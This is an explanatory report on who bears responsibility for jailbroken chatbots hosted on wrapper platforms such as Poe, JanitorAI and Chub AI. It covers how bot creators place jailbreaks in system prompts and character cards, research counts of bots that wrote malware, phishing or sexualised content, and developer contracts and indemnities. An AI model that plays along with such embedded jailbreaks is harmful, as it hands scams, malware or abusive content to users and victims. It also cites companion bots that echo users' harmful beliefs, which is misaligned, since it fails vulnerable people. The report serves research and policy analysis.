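# Who is responsible for jailbroken bots on platforms built on frontier AI models

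## What is a wrapper platform, and how does a jailbroken bot come to run on one?

A wrapper platform is a website or app that gives people access to chatbots running on AI models made by other companies. Many also let users write bots and publish them for strangers to talk to. Writing a bot takes no programming. The user fills in a name, a description and some instructions, picks a model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and has a working bot a few minutes later.

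A jailbroken bot has built-in instructions meant to make the model ignore its developer's rules. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, found people on Reddit, 4chan and Discord helping one another build bots that get around the safeguards of commercial models. The personas examined included sexualized minors, eating-disorder coaches and school shooters. Estimates of how many such bots exist vary, but even one raises the problem of responsibility, because one company trained the model, another hosts the bot, and the author of the instructions may be known only by a screen name.

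### The parties and the vocabulary

The model developer is the company that trains a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other firms' software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. Each request includes an API key, a code that authorizes the request and identifies the account to bill. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One*, a guide for users of a roleplay site, describes the key as a "unique password". This is roughly right, but anyone who copies the key can also run up its owner's bill.

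Some customers instead buy from a cloud reseller, a company that runs other firms' models in its own data centres and sells access to them. The search company DuckDuckGo lists OpenAI and Anthropic as direct suppliers of models for its chat service, and Microsoft's Azure cloud as a backup source for both.

In the simplest case, the wrapper platform is a customer of the developer or a reseller. Bot creators write and publish bots on the platform, and users talk to the bots. App stores distribute the platform's app, payment companies collect its subscriptions and web hosts keep its site online. These businesses never handle a conversation, but they can still hurt the platform commercially.

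The creator's instructions form a system prompt, which the platform sends to the model with every message and the user usually never sees. Poe is a multi-model chat service from the question-and-answer company Quora. Its guide *How to create a prompt bot* explains that the creator picks an underlying bot, writes a prompt and decides whether users can read it. The sample prompts in Poe's *Prompt Bots* include a cat that gets distracted and a "RoastMaster" that answers every message with a comeback but never swears. The creator of a jailbroken bot enters its instructions in the same prompt field.

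Creators also trade bots as character cards, files that hold a personality, a backstory and instructions. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* describes a card that its reporter downloaded from the site Chub AI. The card was an ordinary picture with the bot's text stored in the file's metadata, and it loaded directly into SillyTavern, a chat program that runs on the user's own computer. Deleting a card from a site therefore doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

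A jailbroken bot breaks the rules in a usage policy, the developer's or platform's list of what people may not do with its service. A developer can add a flow-down clause to its contracts, which requires a customer, such as a wrapper platform, to impose the developer's rules on its own users.

Broadly, a jailbreak is text that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, often by presenting the request as fiction or by giving the model a role with its own rules. One bot maker described the method to 404 Media as "gaslighting the AI into thinking it's a character". The placement of the text matters because ChatGPT comes with a system prompt from OpenAI that users cannot edit. In the days of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, bot makers therefore moved to the API, where the customer supplies the system prompt. Models have changed greatly since then, but platforms like Poe still depend on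 being able to set the system prompt.

A user can also type a jailbreak into a bot that was built without one. That case differs for assigning blame, because a jailbroken bot already contains the jailbreak when the chat starts, and the user may not know it is there.

### Four arrangements

Who holds the account with the developer varies from site to site, and most of the later questions about control turn on it.

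The platform may pay the whole cost of running the model. Poe offers this to creators, and also pays them a price per message that they set. Tools.us.org (2026), in *Poe Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, still listed Poe in November 2026 as a service where creators build and monetize bots. FlowGPT worked in a similar way when *FlowGPT Exploring Domains, Output Modalities, and Goals of Community Generated AI Chatbots*, a 2024 study, counted more than 100,000 bots there. Creators chose the model, and users bought tokens called Flux to pay for some of the bots. That description may be out of date, since the company now also has a character app, Emochi, which its competitor DreamGen credits with over 50,000 characters in DreamGen's *Emochi AI Review*. Either way, the model developer has one customer, the platform, which hosts many bots. Poe also lets creators supply the model's address and an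 API key, in which case the developer's customer is the bot creator.

On an own-key platform, users supply their own key to an outside model. 404 Media reported that OpenAI sent JanitorAI a cease-and-desist letter in 2023 and that the site's administrators had to host a model themselves. That in-house model is now the default, but a JanitorAI guide last updated in December 2025 explains how users who want something stronger can connect an outside model. Chub AI users can also choose between the site's own models and a key from OpenAI, DeepSeek or another supplier, according to *CHUB AI*, an unofficial setup guide with notes from May 2026.

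A user is the customer of whichever company supplies their key, so someone with a key from OpenAI is OpenAI's customer. JanitorAI's beginners, though, get their keys from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account. The model's developer then deals with OpenRouter rather than with the user. An outside key also doesn't always lead to a frontier developer. SiliconFlow reported that in April 2026 Chub users on OpenRouter favoured DeepSeek's models, with an older DeepSeek version about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SiliconFlow sells access to models like DeepSeek's, so it has a commercial interest in that ranking, which also leaves out everyone who connects to a developer directly.

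A developer can also run the bot store itself, with no wrapper involved. OpenAI's GPT Store carries "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT to which a builder has added instructions, reference files and tools. OpenAI may run automatic policy checks before publication, and a builder whose GPT fails can change it, sometimes appeal, or keep it private, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. The store still works in early December 2026, but it is closing. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, and the standard retirement date for those made in affected Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026, with some extensions to February 2027. The change applies to all ChatGPT plans, though dates may differ, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, which points builders to plugins that package instructions and connected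 apps. Google will start retiring its equivalent, Gems, in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

Finally, the bot may run on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Chub's paid tiers include several, such as Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and MythoMax, a hobbyist favourite, according to RoboRhythms' *Chub Venus AI Review and the Four-Month Billing Catch*. The developer may have attached licence terms, but it doesn't receive the bot's messages and can't cut off access by revoking a key. López G. and colleagues point out that people can also retrain such models for their own purposes without oversight. If someone has trained a model not to refuse harmful requests, a harmful bot can run on it without a jailbreak.

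A single bot can move between these arrangements. RoboRhythms found that Chub users can switch models mid-conversation, so a chat may begin on an open-weight model that Chub runs and continue on Claude at the user's expense. The switch changes which companies can stop the bot, even though its character card stays the same.

### One message, from the user to the model and back

When someone uses Poe's phone app to write to a bot that a stranger built on Claude, the message does not pass through the Apple or Google app store that supplied the app. The store cannot read the message and can block it only by removing Poe's app.

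The message goes first to Poe's server. Poe can read it, knows which account sent it and can decline to pass it on. The server adds the creator's prompt and the earlier conversation, which the model needs to reply in character. Creators who only write a prompt don't handle the message themselves, but if a creator runs the bot on a separate server, the Poe protocol sends the request there, and the creator's software can read, alter or drop it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, noted in July 2026 that Poe's privacy policy allows outside developers to store chats and train models on them.

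Poe then sends the system prompt and the user's words to Anthropic, or to a reseller that runs Claude on its own machines, so whoever runs the model receives the text of the jailbreak with every message. Anthropic can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs or outputs, or revoke the API key. But the key belongs to Poe, so unless Poe attaches an identifier for the user, Anthropic knows which company sent the message but not which person. If a reseller runs the model, the text may never reach Anthropic.

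A model provider that receives a chat does not necessarily keep it. DuckDuckGo tells its users that OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour, and that Anthropic may retain them where the law requires or to combat malicious use. These terms apply to one privacy-minded customer, and other platforms' terms can differ.

The reply comes back along the same route, and everyone who could read the question can read it too. Poe's server streams the text to the phone as it arrives. A platform that wants to check the complete reply before the user sees it can't stream it, so the user has to wait.

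On an own-key platform, messages take much the same route, but the account with the model supplier belongs to the user rather than the platform. Messages on JanitorAI still pass through its servers even when the user pays another company for the model. Routeway, a model vendor, attributes one common error to JanitorAI's servers failing before the message reaches Routeway. SillyTavern, by contrast, runs on the user's computer and contacts the model supplier directly, so the site that offered the character card receives none of the conversation.

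| Arrangement | Account that the developer sees | Who can read and block the message | Who knows the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform pays (Poe) | The platform's or a reseller's | Platform; whoever runs the model; the creator, if the bot runs on the creator's server | Platform |
| User brings a key (JanitorAI, Chub AI) | The user's or a middleman's | Platform; any middleman; whoever runs the model | Platform, by login; whoever issued the key, by account |
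| Developer's own store (GPT Store) | The user's ChatGPT account | Developer | Developer |
| Open-weight model (Chub AI's paid tiers) | None | Platform; any company that runs the model for it | Platform |

The GPT Store has the fewest gaps because OpenAI alone holds the bot's instructions, the messages and the identity of the account. Users must sign in to chat, and builders cannot view individual conversations. If a GPT connects to an outside service, however, that service may receive parts of what the user types.

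### Three senses of "responsible"

People who call a company responsible for a jailbroken bot may mean that it could have prevented the harm, that it was obliged to, or that it is liable, meaning a court or regulator can make it pay. Whether the company could have prevented the harm is a question of fact, and the table above gives a first answer. An obligation to prevent it comes from a contract, a statute, a regulator's order or the general duty to take reasonable care.

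Often one of these exists without the others. An app store can remove a platform's app without owing the platform's users any duty to do so. A contract may require a platform to police its bots, but a user harmed by a bot may have no right to sue under it, because the platform made the promise to the developer. Liability may also be worth little in practice if the company is bankrupt, because anyone with a valid claim has to share what is left with its other creditors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October, in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, that Character.AI, one of the sites that López G. and colleagues credit with pioneering easy-to-make character bots, is bankrupt.

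Intermediary liability is the law on when a service is legally responsible for what other people do or publish through it. Much of it consists of safe harbours, which are rules that protect intermediaries from liability, often on conditions. The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a host that does not know about illegal content, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and for most claims this protection does not require the service to act when notified.

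Legislators wrote both rules with human posts in mind. The rules are harder to apply to a bot's reply, because a model composes it from a creator's instructions and a user's message, and it is debatable whether that makes it somebody else's information. Law and economics scholars would start with the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For a jailbroken bot, that party may depend on the arrangement, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot intervene.

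## How many jailbroken bots are there, and what do they do?

Nobody knows how many jailbroken bots there are. Researchers have counted some on a handful of platforms, and their totals vary from about 200 to about 16,000, mostly because they counted different things. The team with the smallest total asked bots to misbehave and counted only those that did. The teams with the largest totals searched names, tags and instructions for suspicious words. The latest count covers January 2025, and there doesn't seem to be one from 2026.

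### Bots that failed a test

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched Poe and FlowGPT for bots that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. ("Malla" is their abbreviation for a malicious application built on a language model.) In 2023 they ran 73 search terms, drawn from adverts on criminal forums, and found 749 bots. A text classifier picked out 571 whose titles, descriptions or visible prompts looked suspicious. The team then asked these bots for all three kinds of content, making each request three times. They counted a bot if at least one answer was usable, which meant code that compiled, an email that most people could read or a page that opened in a browser. They counted 198 bots in total, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

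Nearly all of the 198 bots were jailbroken in the strict sense. The jailbreak was publicly visible for 143 of them, and the researchers extracted it from 54 of the other 55. All but two bots ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including 174 on GPT-3.5. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model trained partly on explicit text. The bots belonged to 163 different accounts, so banning a few prolific offenders would not have achieved much.

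One usable answer is a low bar. The selection test also didn't require evidence that the same model would have refused without the bot's instructions, so some of the 198 may have been no more dangerous than plain GPT-3.5. But the search covered only two platforms and could find only bots whose creators described them in roughly the words the team was looking for, so 198 is probably too low as a count of bots built for cybercrime in 2023.

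The paper's headline total of 212 includes another 14 services, which sellers advertised on underground markets for between a few dollars and $199 a month. These are harder to interpret. The team obtained working copies of nine, four of which ran on models with so few safeguards that they needed no jailbreak. It also paid for three others, including the much-publicised WormGPT, but never received access. Across the bots and the services, Lin and colleagues collected 182 distinct jailbreak prompts, which targeted five models available to anyone through an API.

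### Bots with suspicious labels

Keyword searches produce much larger numbers. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) gathered 786,036 bots from six stores, including Poe, FlowGPT and Character.AI. They could read the instructions of 57,317 and classed 15,996 of these as having "malicious intent". The share was 54% on FlowGPT and 20% on Poe, compared with about 3% on OpenAI's GPT Store.

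FlowGPT's 54% amounts to 13,562 bots, roughly 190 times as many as Lin and colleagues had found there. The site was growing, but most of the gap comes from how "malicious" was defined. A bot counted as malicious if a language model gave its instructions a high enough toxicity score and the instructions contained at least two entries from a dictionary of 31,783 "toxic" words. The most frequent matches included "intimate", "love", "fight" and "power". A fairly tame romance character could meet the dictionary test, and so could a bot whose creator had told it to avoid violent or explicit language. The toxicity score should exclude some of these bots, though the threshold was not high.

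Counts that rely on visible instructions are also biased toward missing jailbroken bots. Most platforms let creators hide a bot's instructions, and the creator of a jailbroken bot has more reason to hide them than the creator of a recipe assistant.

Hou and colleagues also ran a test closer to Lin's. They selected suspicious bots whose text matched a list of 232 cybercrime keywords. They then asked these bots, in ordinary language, for things like malware and phishing emails, and 616 complied, or about 1% of all the bots with readable instructions. I would be wary of treating even that as a rate for all bots, since the researchers tested only those that matched the keywords.

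The most alarming total comes from the Graphika study introduced earlier, in which López G. and colleagues reported over 10,000 bots that presented sexualised minors. They searched five character platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for bots active on January 31, 2025. Nearly all the bots they reported were on Chub AI, and the other four sites had just over 100 between them. On Chub AI, they counted 7,140 bots labelled as sexualised underage girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage and capable of explicit scenarios. They don't say whether a bot could be in both groups. If many were, the true total would be closer to 7,000 than to 10,000, but still in the thousands.

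More importantly, these are counts of labels, and the analysts did not talk to the bots. They also describe jailbreaks embedded in character cards without saying how many of the 10,000 cards contained one. The figure therefore measures how many people published such characters, not how many bots were jailbroken. Fortune earlier counted more than 500 underage sexual scenarios on Chub AI, but it used a different definition, so the difference between the two figures isn't evidence of growth.

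Extremist characters were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform out of tens or hundreds of thousands of bots. But they have persisted. Futurism reported in 2026 that simple keyword searches on Character.AI still turned up romanticised versions of mass murderers.

| Researchers | What they counted | Where and when | How they checked | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Bots that wrote malware, phishing emails or scam pages | Poe and FlowGPT, 2023 | Asked the bots | 198 |
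| Hou and colleagues | Bots with "malicious" instructions | Six stores, published 2024 | Word list and language model | 15,996 |
| Hou and colleagues | Bots that helped with cybercrime | Same collection | Asked bots matching keywords | 616 |
| López G. and colleagues | Characters presenting sexualised minors | Five platforms, January 2025 | Read labels and cards | Over 10,000 |

### What the bots produce

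Most of what jailbroken bots do is sexual. *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines FlowGPT bots tagged "NSFW" ("not safe for work", a label for explicit material). FlowGPT personalises its search results, so on May 22, 2024 the researchers searched from four accounts, two with a month's history of using such bots and two with none. From 950 results they kept the 376 that were in English, carried the tag and had at least 1,000 conversations, so the sample describes popular bots. These bots came from 190 creators and averaged about 70,000 conversations each, or some 26 million in all.

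About three quarters of the bots were characters, such as a game heroine, a stepmother or a psychologist. Another 63 wrote stories. The rest were image generators or "do anything now" bots, which are named after a well-known jailbreak and promise to answer any request. The paper first lists 15 "do anything now" bots and 21 image generators, but its detailed descriptions swap the two numbers. The "do anything now" figure is probably 21, because a later breakdown of the bots' profile pictures also has 15 image generators.

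By either number, about one in twenty adult-tagged bots advertises a jailbreak. The proportion containing one could be much higher, because the researchers couldn't see the creators' prompts. For instance, a stepmother character running on a commercial model might well need a jailbreak to stay in role.

Li and colleagues analysed 307 chats that users had made public, running each side's messages through two automated detectors, one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the other supplied by Google. With the OpenAI-based detector, 22.8% of the chats were classed as having sexual material from the bot but none from the user. With Google's, the share was 16.6%. Every one of these users had opened a bot tagged as explicit, so the material was not truly unprompted. The detectors also looked for explicit wording, so they would have missed requests from users who hinted or just told the bot to carry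 on. The chats may not be typical either, because users chose which ones to publish. The figures are still useful evidence that the creator's instructions, and not only the user's messages, can steer a chat towards explicit material.

The same detectors disagreed widely about violence, which OpenAI's model found in 18.9% of the bots' side of the chats and Google's in 4.9%. OpenAI's labels for violence in the bots' replies also matched human reviewers' labels poorly, so neither percentage is very reliable.

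The "do anything now" bots offered hacking help, drug recipes and bomb instructions. Some of their answers were more shocking than useful. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one bot recommended starting with a massive amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Lin and colleagues measured quality more systematically and found the jailbroken bots unreliable. When asked for malicious code, the bots on Poe produced code that compiled 26% of the time on average, and those on FlowGPT 30%. When asked for a scam website, the bots refused on ethical grounds about half the time, despite being jailbroken. Only about one phishing email in twenty was both readable and able to get past a spam filter. The code that did compile was more worrying, because almost all of it passed VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once. Two security professionals examined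 30 such samples, half from the underground services and half from the Poe and FlowGPT bots, and judged 26 to be malicious.

Bots that encourage eating disorders are different because they do harm through the tone of the conversation and don't need to supply secret information. Graphika's analysts did talk to some of these, mainly on Character.AI. An "ana buddy" (short for anorexia buddy) responded with delight when an analyst claimed to be on a 48-hour water fast. A "coach" opened with insults. López G. and colleagues give no total for this group, but they easily got similar coaching from leading developers' general-purpose chatbots, which suggests that a hidden jailbreak was not always necessary.

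### Whether an old bot still works, and on which model

Bots can stay online for months. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the bots' names, and FlowGPT didn't answer. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 bots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the others had gone because of their report. They also notified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but mention no response from them.

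The seller of XXXGPT, a hacking service that cost $90 a month on underground markets, put a free demonstration of it on Poe. The demonstration stayed up throughout the team's monitoring period, from July 2023 to March 2024.

A bot can also stay online after it has stopped working. Three of the underground services stopped working in January 2024 when OpenAI retired the old models behind them, though no one had shut the services down. Other bots have a model that is still running, or their platform has moved them to a newer one, but the old jailbreak may no longer work. Creo (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined over two million real conversations and found that models' replies had become less toxic over time while users' attacks had not changed much. Many bots from 2023 therefore probably get refusals now. But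 creators also adapt. The communities that López G. and colleagues followed ranked new models by how readily they would play explicit roles. No one seems to have retested a large set of old bots.

It is equally hard to tell which company's model a bot is using. FlowGPT let users choose from a range of models, so two people could use the same bot with different models. On Chub AI, some of the cards that presented sexualised minors listed GPT-4 as compatible. One such card had 109,000 recorded chats, but it also listed two open-weight models, Goliath and Mixtral, and the chat count doesn't show how many chats used each model.

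*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, provides better evidence about Chub's own models. It contains answers that four companies gave under a legal notice, covering July to September 2025. Chub AI told the regulator that all the models behind its service were "community fine-tuned", meaning that volunteers had retrained them and shared the results. So only users with an outside key, whether their own or one bought from the resellers that Graphika found on 4chan, could have run these characters on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The number who did so is unknown, and it greatly affects whether OpenAI or Anthropic could have done anything about the 10,000 characters.

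### How much harm follows

There is little direct evidence that jailbroken bots have caused harm through cybercrime. The malicious bots on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary bots. But some of those uses could have come from curious teenagers or security researchers rather than criminals.

To get closer to how real victims would respond, Lin and colleagues showed 83 people a mixture of genuine emails, ordinary phishing emails and phishing emails written by malicious bots and services. People recognised 78% of the AI-written ones as phishing, compared with 69% of the ordinary ones, and the AI-written scam websites were also easier to spot. The emails had no sender addresses and the websites had no web addresses, which removed clues that people normally rely on. More importantly, the models dated from 2023. Today's models write far better,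 so the result is weak evidence of how well a working jailbreak would deceive people in 2026.

The researchers also compared their samples with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, and found no close match. VirusTotal had no record of their malware samples either. They acknowledge that this was a weak test, because a criminal who worded a request differently would have got different text.

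A platform will have few confirmed reports, however many offending sexualised characters it hosts, if no one on its staff has the job of looking and ordinary users don't complain. According to eSafety, Chub AI confirmed 47 reports of child sexual exploitation material worldwide in the three months to September 2025, while Character.AI confirmed 1,527. Yet nearly all the offending characters in Graphika's survey were on Chub. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and Chub had none. All 47 of Chub's reports came from "trusted flaggers", outside bodies with recognised expertise, and all concerned drawings.

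Counting jailbroken bots would also miss much of the harm that chatbots do. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers played nine invented users, some expressing dangerous intentions or harmful beliefs, across 25 scenarios on Character.AI. They judged 35.7% of the replies harmful, most often because the bot was supportive, agreeing with or echoing someone it should have challenged. A bot can do that without a jailbreak, so removing every jailbroken bot from a platform would not solve this problem.

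## What do the contracts require, and whom do they bind?

The creator of a jailbroken bot breaks the model developer's rules, usually without having agreed to them. The developer contracts with its customer, which on a site like Poe is the platform. The platform promises the developer to keep its users within the rules, and the creator makes a separate promise to the platform. Someone harmed by the bot may have a contract with the platform or no contract at all.

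A small platform gets the developer's standard terms when it signs up online. A company the size of Quora may have negotiated its own terms, which neither side would have much reason to publish.

### What the developers ban

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban jailbreaking, whatever the bot then produces. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from bypassing the model's guardrails by instructing it to produce harmful outputs, unless Anthropic has authorized this. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "circumventing our safeguards". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits "manipulating the model to contravene our policies".

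The three companies' rules differ most on sexual content, which is what most jailbroken bots are for. Anthropic bans erotic chats outright. Google bans pornographic content but may make exceptions on artistic grounds. OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors, but has no general ban on sexual content for adults. A romance character for adults could therefore break Anthropic's content rules but not OpenAI's. However, if GPT refuses to play the character and the creator writes a jailbreak, the creator breaks OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards.

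Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also bars customers from using Gemini in a service that is aimed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to use. A platform can break this rule even if it hosts no bad bots, and many character sites would struggle to show that teenagers are unlikely to visit.

### Who has to police the users

Only Google has a flow-down clause in the strict sense. Its general API terms (Google, 2021), which still apply to Gemini, oblige customers to require their own users to follow the law and Google's terms, and forbid customers to "knowingly enable" violations. A platform that copies Google's rules into its own terms, and removes the bots it knows are breaking them, can fairly argue that it has complied.

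OpenAI and Anthropic require more of their customers. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement barred customers from letting their users bypass safety measures and held customers responsible for everything those users did through their apps. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the current agreement to January 1, 2026, so the wording may have changed. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow "Customer and its Users" to use Claude only in line with the usage policy and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

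Anthropic once set an easier standard for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud, asking them to make "reasonable efforts" to get their users to comply (Anthropic, 2024). A platform that checks its 100,000 bots carefully but misses one has probably still made reasonable efforts. Under Anthropic's current direct terms, it is probably in breach as soon as someone uses that bot to break the policy. OpenAI's standard falls somewhere in between, because a platform could argue that it doesn't "permit" what it doesn't know about.

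None of these clauses specifies how a platform must police its users. They don't require it to review bots before publication, answer complaints by a deadline or employ any safety staff. They also don't distinguish between the person who wrote the jailbreak and the person who innocently opened the bot, since both are "users".

### What happens after a breach

All three developers may cut off a customer whose users break the rules. Anthropic can suspend any part of its service if it reasonably believes that a user is violating the policy, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Google can suspend access without notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let it first ask the customer to suspend the offending user. No developer promises its customers that it will use these powers.

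The contracts also settle who pays if an outsider sues. They do this through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. If a platform hosts a bot built on Claude that encourages eating disorders, and a user's family sues Anthropic, the platform would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, because the bot violates Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's terms generally limit each side's liability to twelve months of fees, but this limit doesn't apply to indemnities.

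However, the platform doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violations of law. The family would probably accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing, such as selling an unsafe product, and it and the platform could then argue at length over how much of the claim the indemnity covers. OpenAI's 2025 indemnity was wider. It covered any claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer had broken no rule, and had no matching exception for OpenAI's own fault.

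In return, the developers offer only narrow protection. OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but not against a lawsuit over self-harm. A jailbreak may void even this indemnity. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the indemnity for a model's output lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. That passage covers enterprise customers, but ConductAtlas lists the same exclusions for the API. If a stranger publishes a jailbroken bot that imitates a film character, the platform could lose its indemnity against a claim by the studio.

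| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contract | Services agreement, May 2025 version | Commercial terms, June 2025 | API terms, 2021, plus Gemini terms, March 2026 |
| Sexual content for adults | No general ban | Banned | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Customer's duty over its users | Must not permit breaches; responsible for all activity | Users must comply; responsible for all activity | Must require users to comply; must not knowingly enable breaches |
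| Developer's powers | Ask customer to suspend the user; suspend customer | Suspend all or part of the service | Suspend without notice |
| Customer covers developer for | Claims about its app, its content or a breach | Claims about inputs or policy violations | Misuse or breach by the customer or its users, if the customer is a business |
| Developer covers customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing in these terms |
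| Resale | Intermediaries need approval (since November 2026) | Needs approval | No sublicensing |
| Rights for outsiders | Expressly none | Not mentioned | Expressly none |

An indemnity doesn't stop the family from suing Anthropic. It requires the platform to reimburse Anthropic afterwards, and a small platform may not be able to pay.

### Where the chain breaks

Poe passes the developers' rules on to bot creators. Its March 2026 terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, make creators responsible for keeping their bots within the policies of the outside models that power them. Poe can delete bots that break its terms or create risk for the company. Quora's *Usage Guidelines* warn that outside models may come with extra restrictions, for example on adult content. Creators have to find and read the right policy themselves, and a bot they haven't changed can stop complying when the model's developer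 changes its rules.

Other intermediaries spell out the duty in more detail. DataRobot sells AI software to businesses, and its *AI Policy* (2026) lists the model providers' terms one by one and applies them as though the user were dealing with the provider directly.

But a Poe creator makes this promise to Quora, not to Anthropic. If the creator breaks it, Quora can delete the bot and could in principle sue. Anthropic would find it much harder to sue for breach of contract because it has no agreement with the creator. It could try to argue that Quora's clause exists partly for Anthropic's benefit, but few companies would sue a hobbyist known only by a screen name on that basis.

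Anthropic states that its usage policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude. But a contract needs agreement, so a company can't normally bind strangers by announcing that its rules apply to them. The standard contract of xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, states explicitly that giving a customer's users access creates no contractual relationship between them and xAI, and that the customer remains responsible for them.

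A creator who deals directly with the model developer is bound by the developer's terms. A Poe creator who supplies an API key has accepted the terms that came with it. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* likewise bind anyone who builds an app for use inside OpenAI's products, or a link between a custom GPT and an outside service.

On an own-key platform such as JanitorAI, a user who connects a Gemini key has a contract with Google, but the platform may not. JanitorAI could therefore host the jailbreak and relay every message without having promised Google anything. OpenAI's cease-and-desist letter changed how JanitorAI worked, but a letter is a weaker threat than suspension, and a provider can't suspend a company that has no account.

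The developer can rely only on the user's promises, which the user is poorly placed to keep. Google offers the Gemini API only for professional or business purposes, and Anthropic's commercial terms also exclude consumer use. A hobbyist who buys a key for roleplay may therefore be in breach before sending a message. The indemnity in Google's terms wouldn't help Google much either, because it applies only to businesses.

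Users may break the rules just by pasting their API key into someone else's website. OpenAI's 2025 agreement prohibited customers from transferring API keys to third parties, and Google tells customers to keep their keys confidential. It is debatable whether entering a key for personal chats counts as a transfer. If it does, every site that accepts users' OpenAI keys depends on those users breaking their contracts, including users whose bots are harmless.

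### Resellers and other middlemen

A platform that rents a model through a cloud reseller may be bound by the developer's contract as well as the reseller's. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, may also have to accept a licence from the model's seller. A platform that rents Claude this way can therefore owe duties to both Amazon and Anthropic.

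The developer may still know less about what happens. An older, undated set of terms for Claude on Bedrock gave Anthropic usage figures and alerts about harmful content, but not the customers' messages. Anthropic would have had the right to object to a jailbroken bot, but it could not have read the prompts used to jailbreak it.

Middlemen like OpenRouter add another company between the model's developer and the user. When a JanitorAI user connects through OpenRouter, the developer has no contract with the user and perhaps none with JanitorAI. Developers protect themselves mainly by controlling who may resell access to their models. Anthropic bans reselling or proxying Claude without authorization. Google's Gemini terms of May 2024 barred customers from using Gemini to power another API. The March 2026 terms no longer contain that sentence, though Google's general API terms still forbid customers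 from sublicensing an API or offering a close copy of it to others.

Until October 2022, OpenAI made developers wait for approval before launching an app. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register apps and relied on monitoring instead. It became stricter again on November 20, 2026, and now requires advance approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that lets third parties reach its models directly. An app that only uses a model to power its features doesn't need this approval.

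OpenRouter looks like an intermediary of this kind. Poe is harder to classify. It lets people choose a model by name and chat with it, which resembles direct access, but it also hosts bots with their own instructions and personalities, which looks more like an ordinary app. OpenAI's policy doesn't define the term. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements still apply, including any permissions in them, so a platform with an older deal may not need to ask permission. If a platform does need to, OpenAI can find out how it polices its bots before any of them cause harm. OpenAI hasn't published the standards it will apply.

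### Why an injured outsider can't rely on a usage policy

Suppose a jailbroken bot writes a phishing email and the recipient loses money. The developer's policy banned phishing, and the platform had promised to follow it. It might seem that the victim could sue the platform for breaking its promise, or the developer for not enforcing it.

Neither claim is promising under contract law. An outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give outsiders that right, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Google's API terms both rule this out. Anthropic's commercial terms don't address the point, which leaves a victim slightly more room to argue. But the victim would still have to show that Anthropic and the platform intended to let people in the victim's position sue, and little in the terms suggests that they did.

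Another problem with a claim against the developer is that the developer never promised to enforce the policy. Anthropic writes that it "may" warn, limit or suspend violators. Google adds that it gives up no rights if it doesn't act on a breach straight away. A developer that ignores a jailbroken bot for months may have behaved badly, but it probably hasn't broken its contract with the platform, let alone one with the victim.

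People who use the platform are in a somewhat better position because they have a contract with it, though it may be of little use to them. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Poe Terms of Service*, Quora limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous twelve months, which would be nothing for someone on a free account. Users in the United States and Canada must also take disputes to individual arbitration and can't join a class action.

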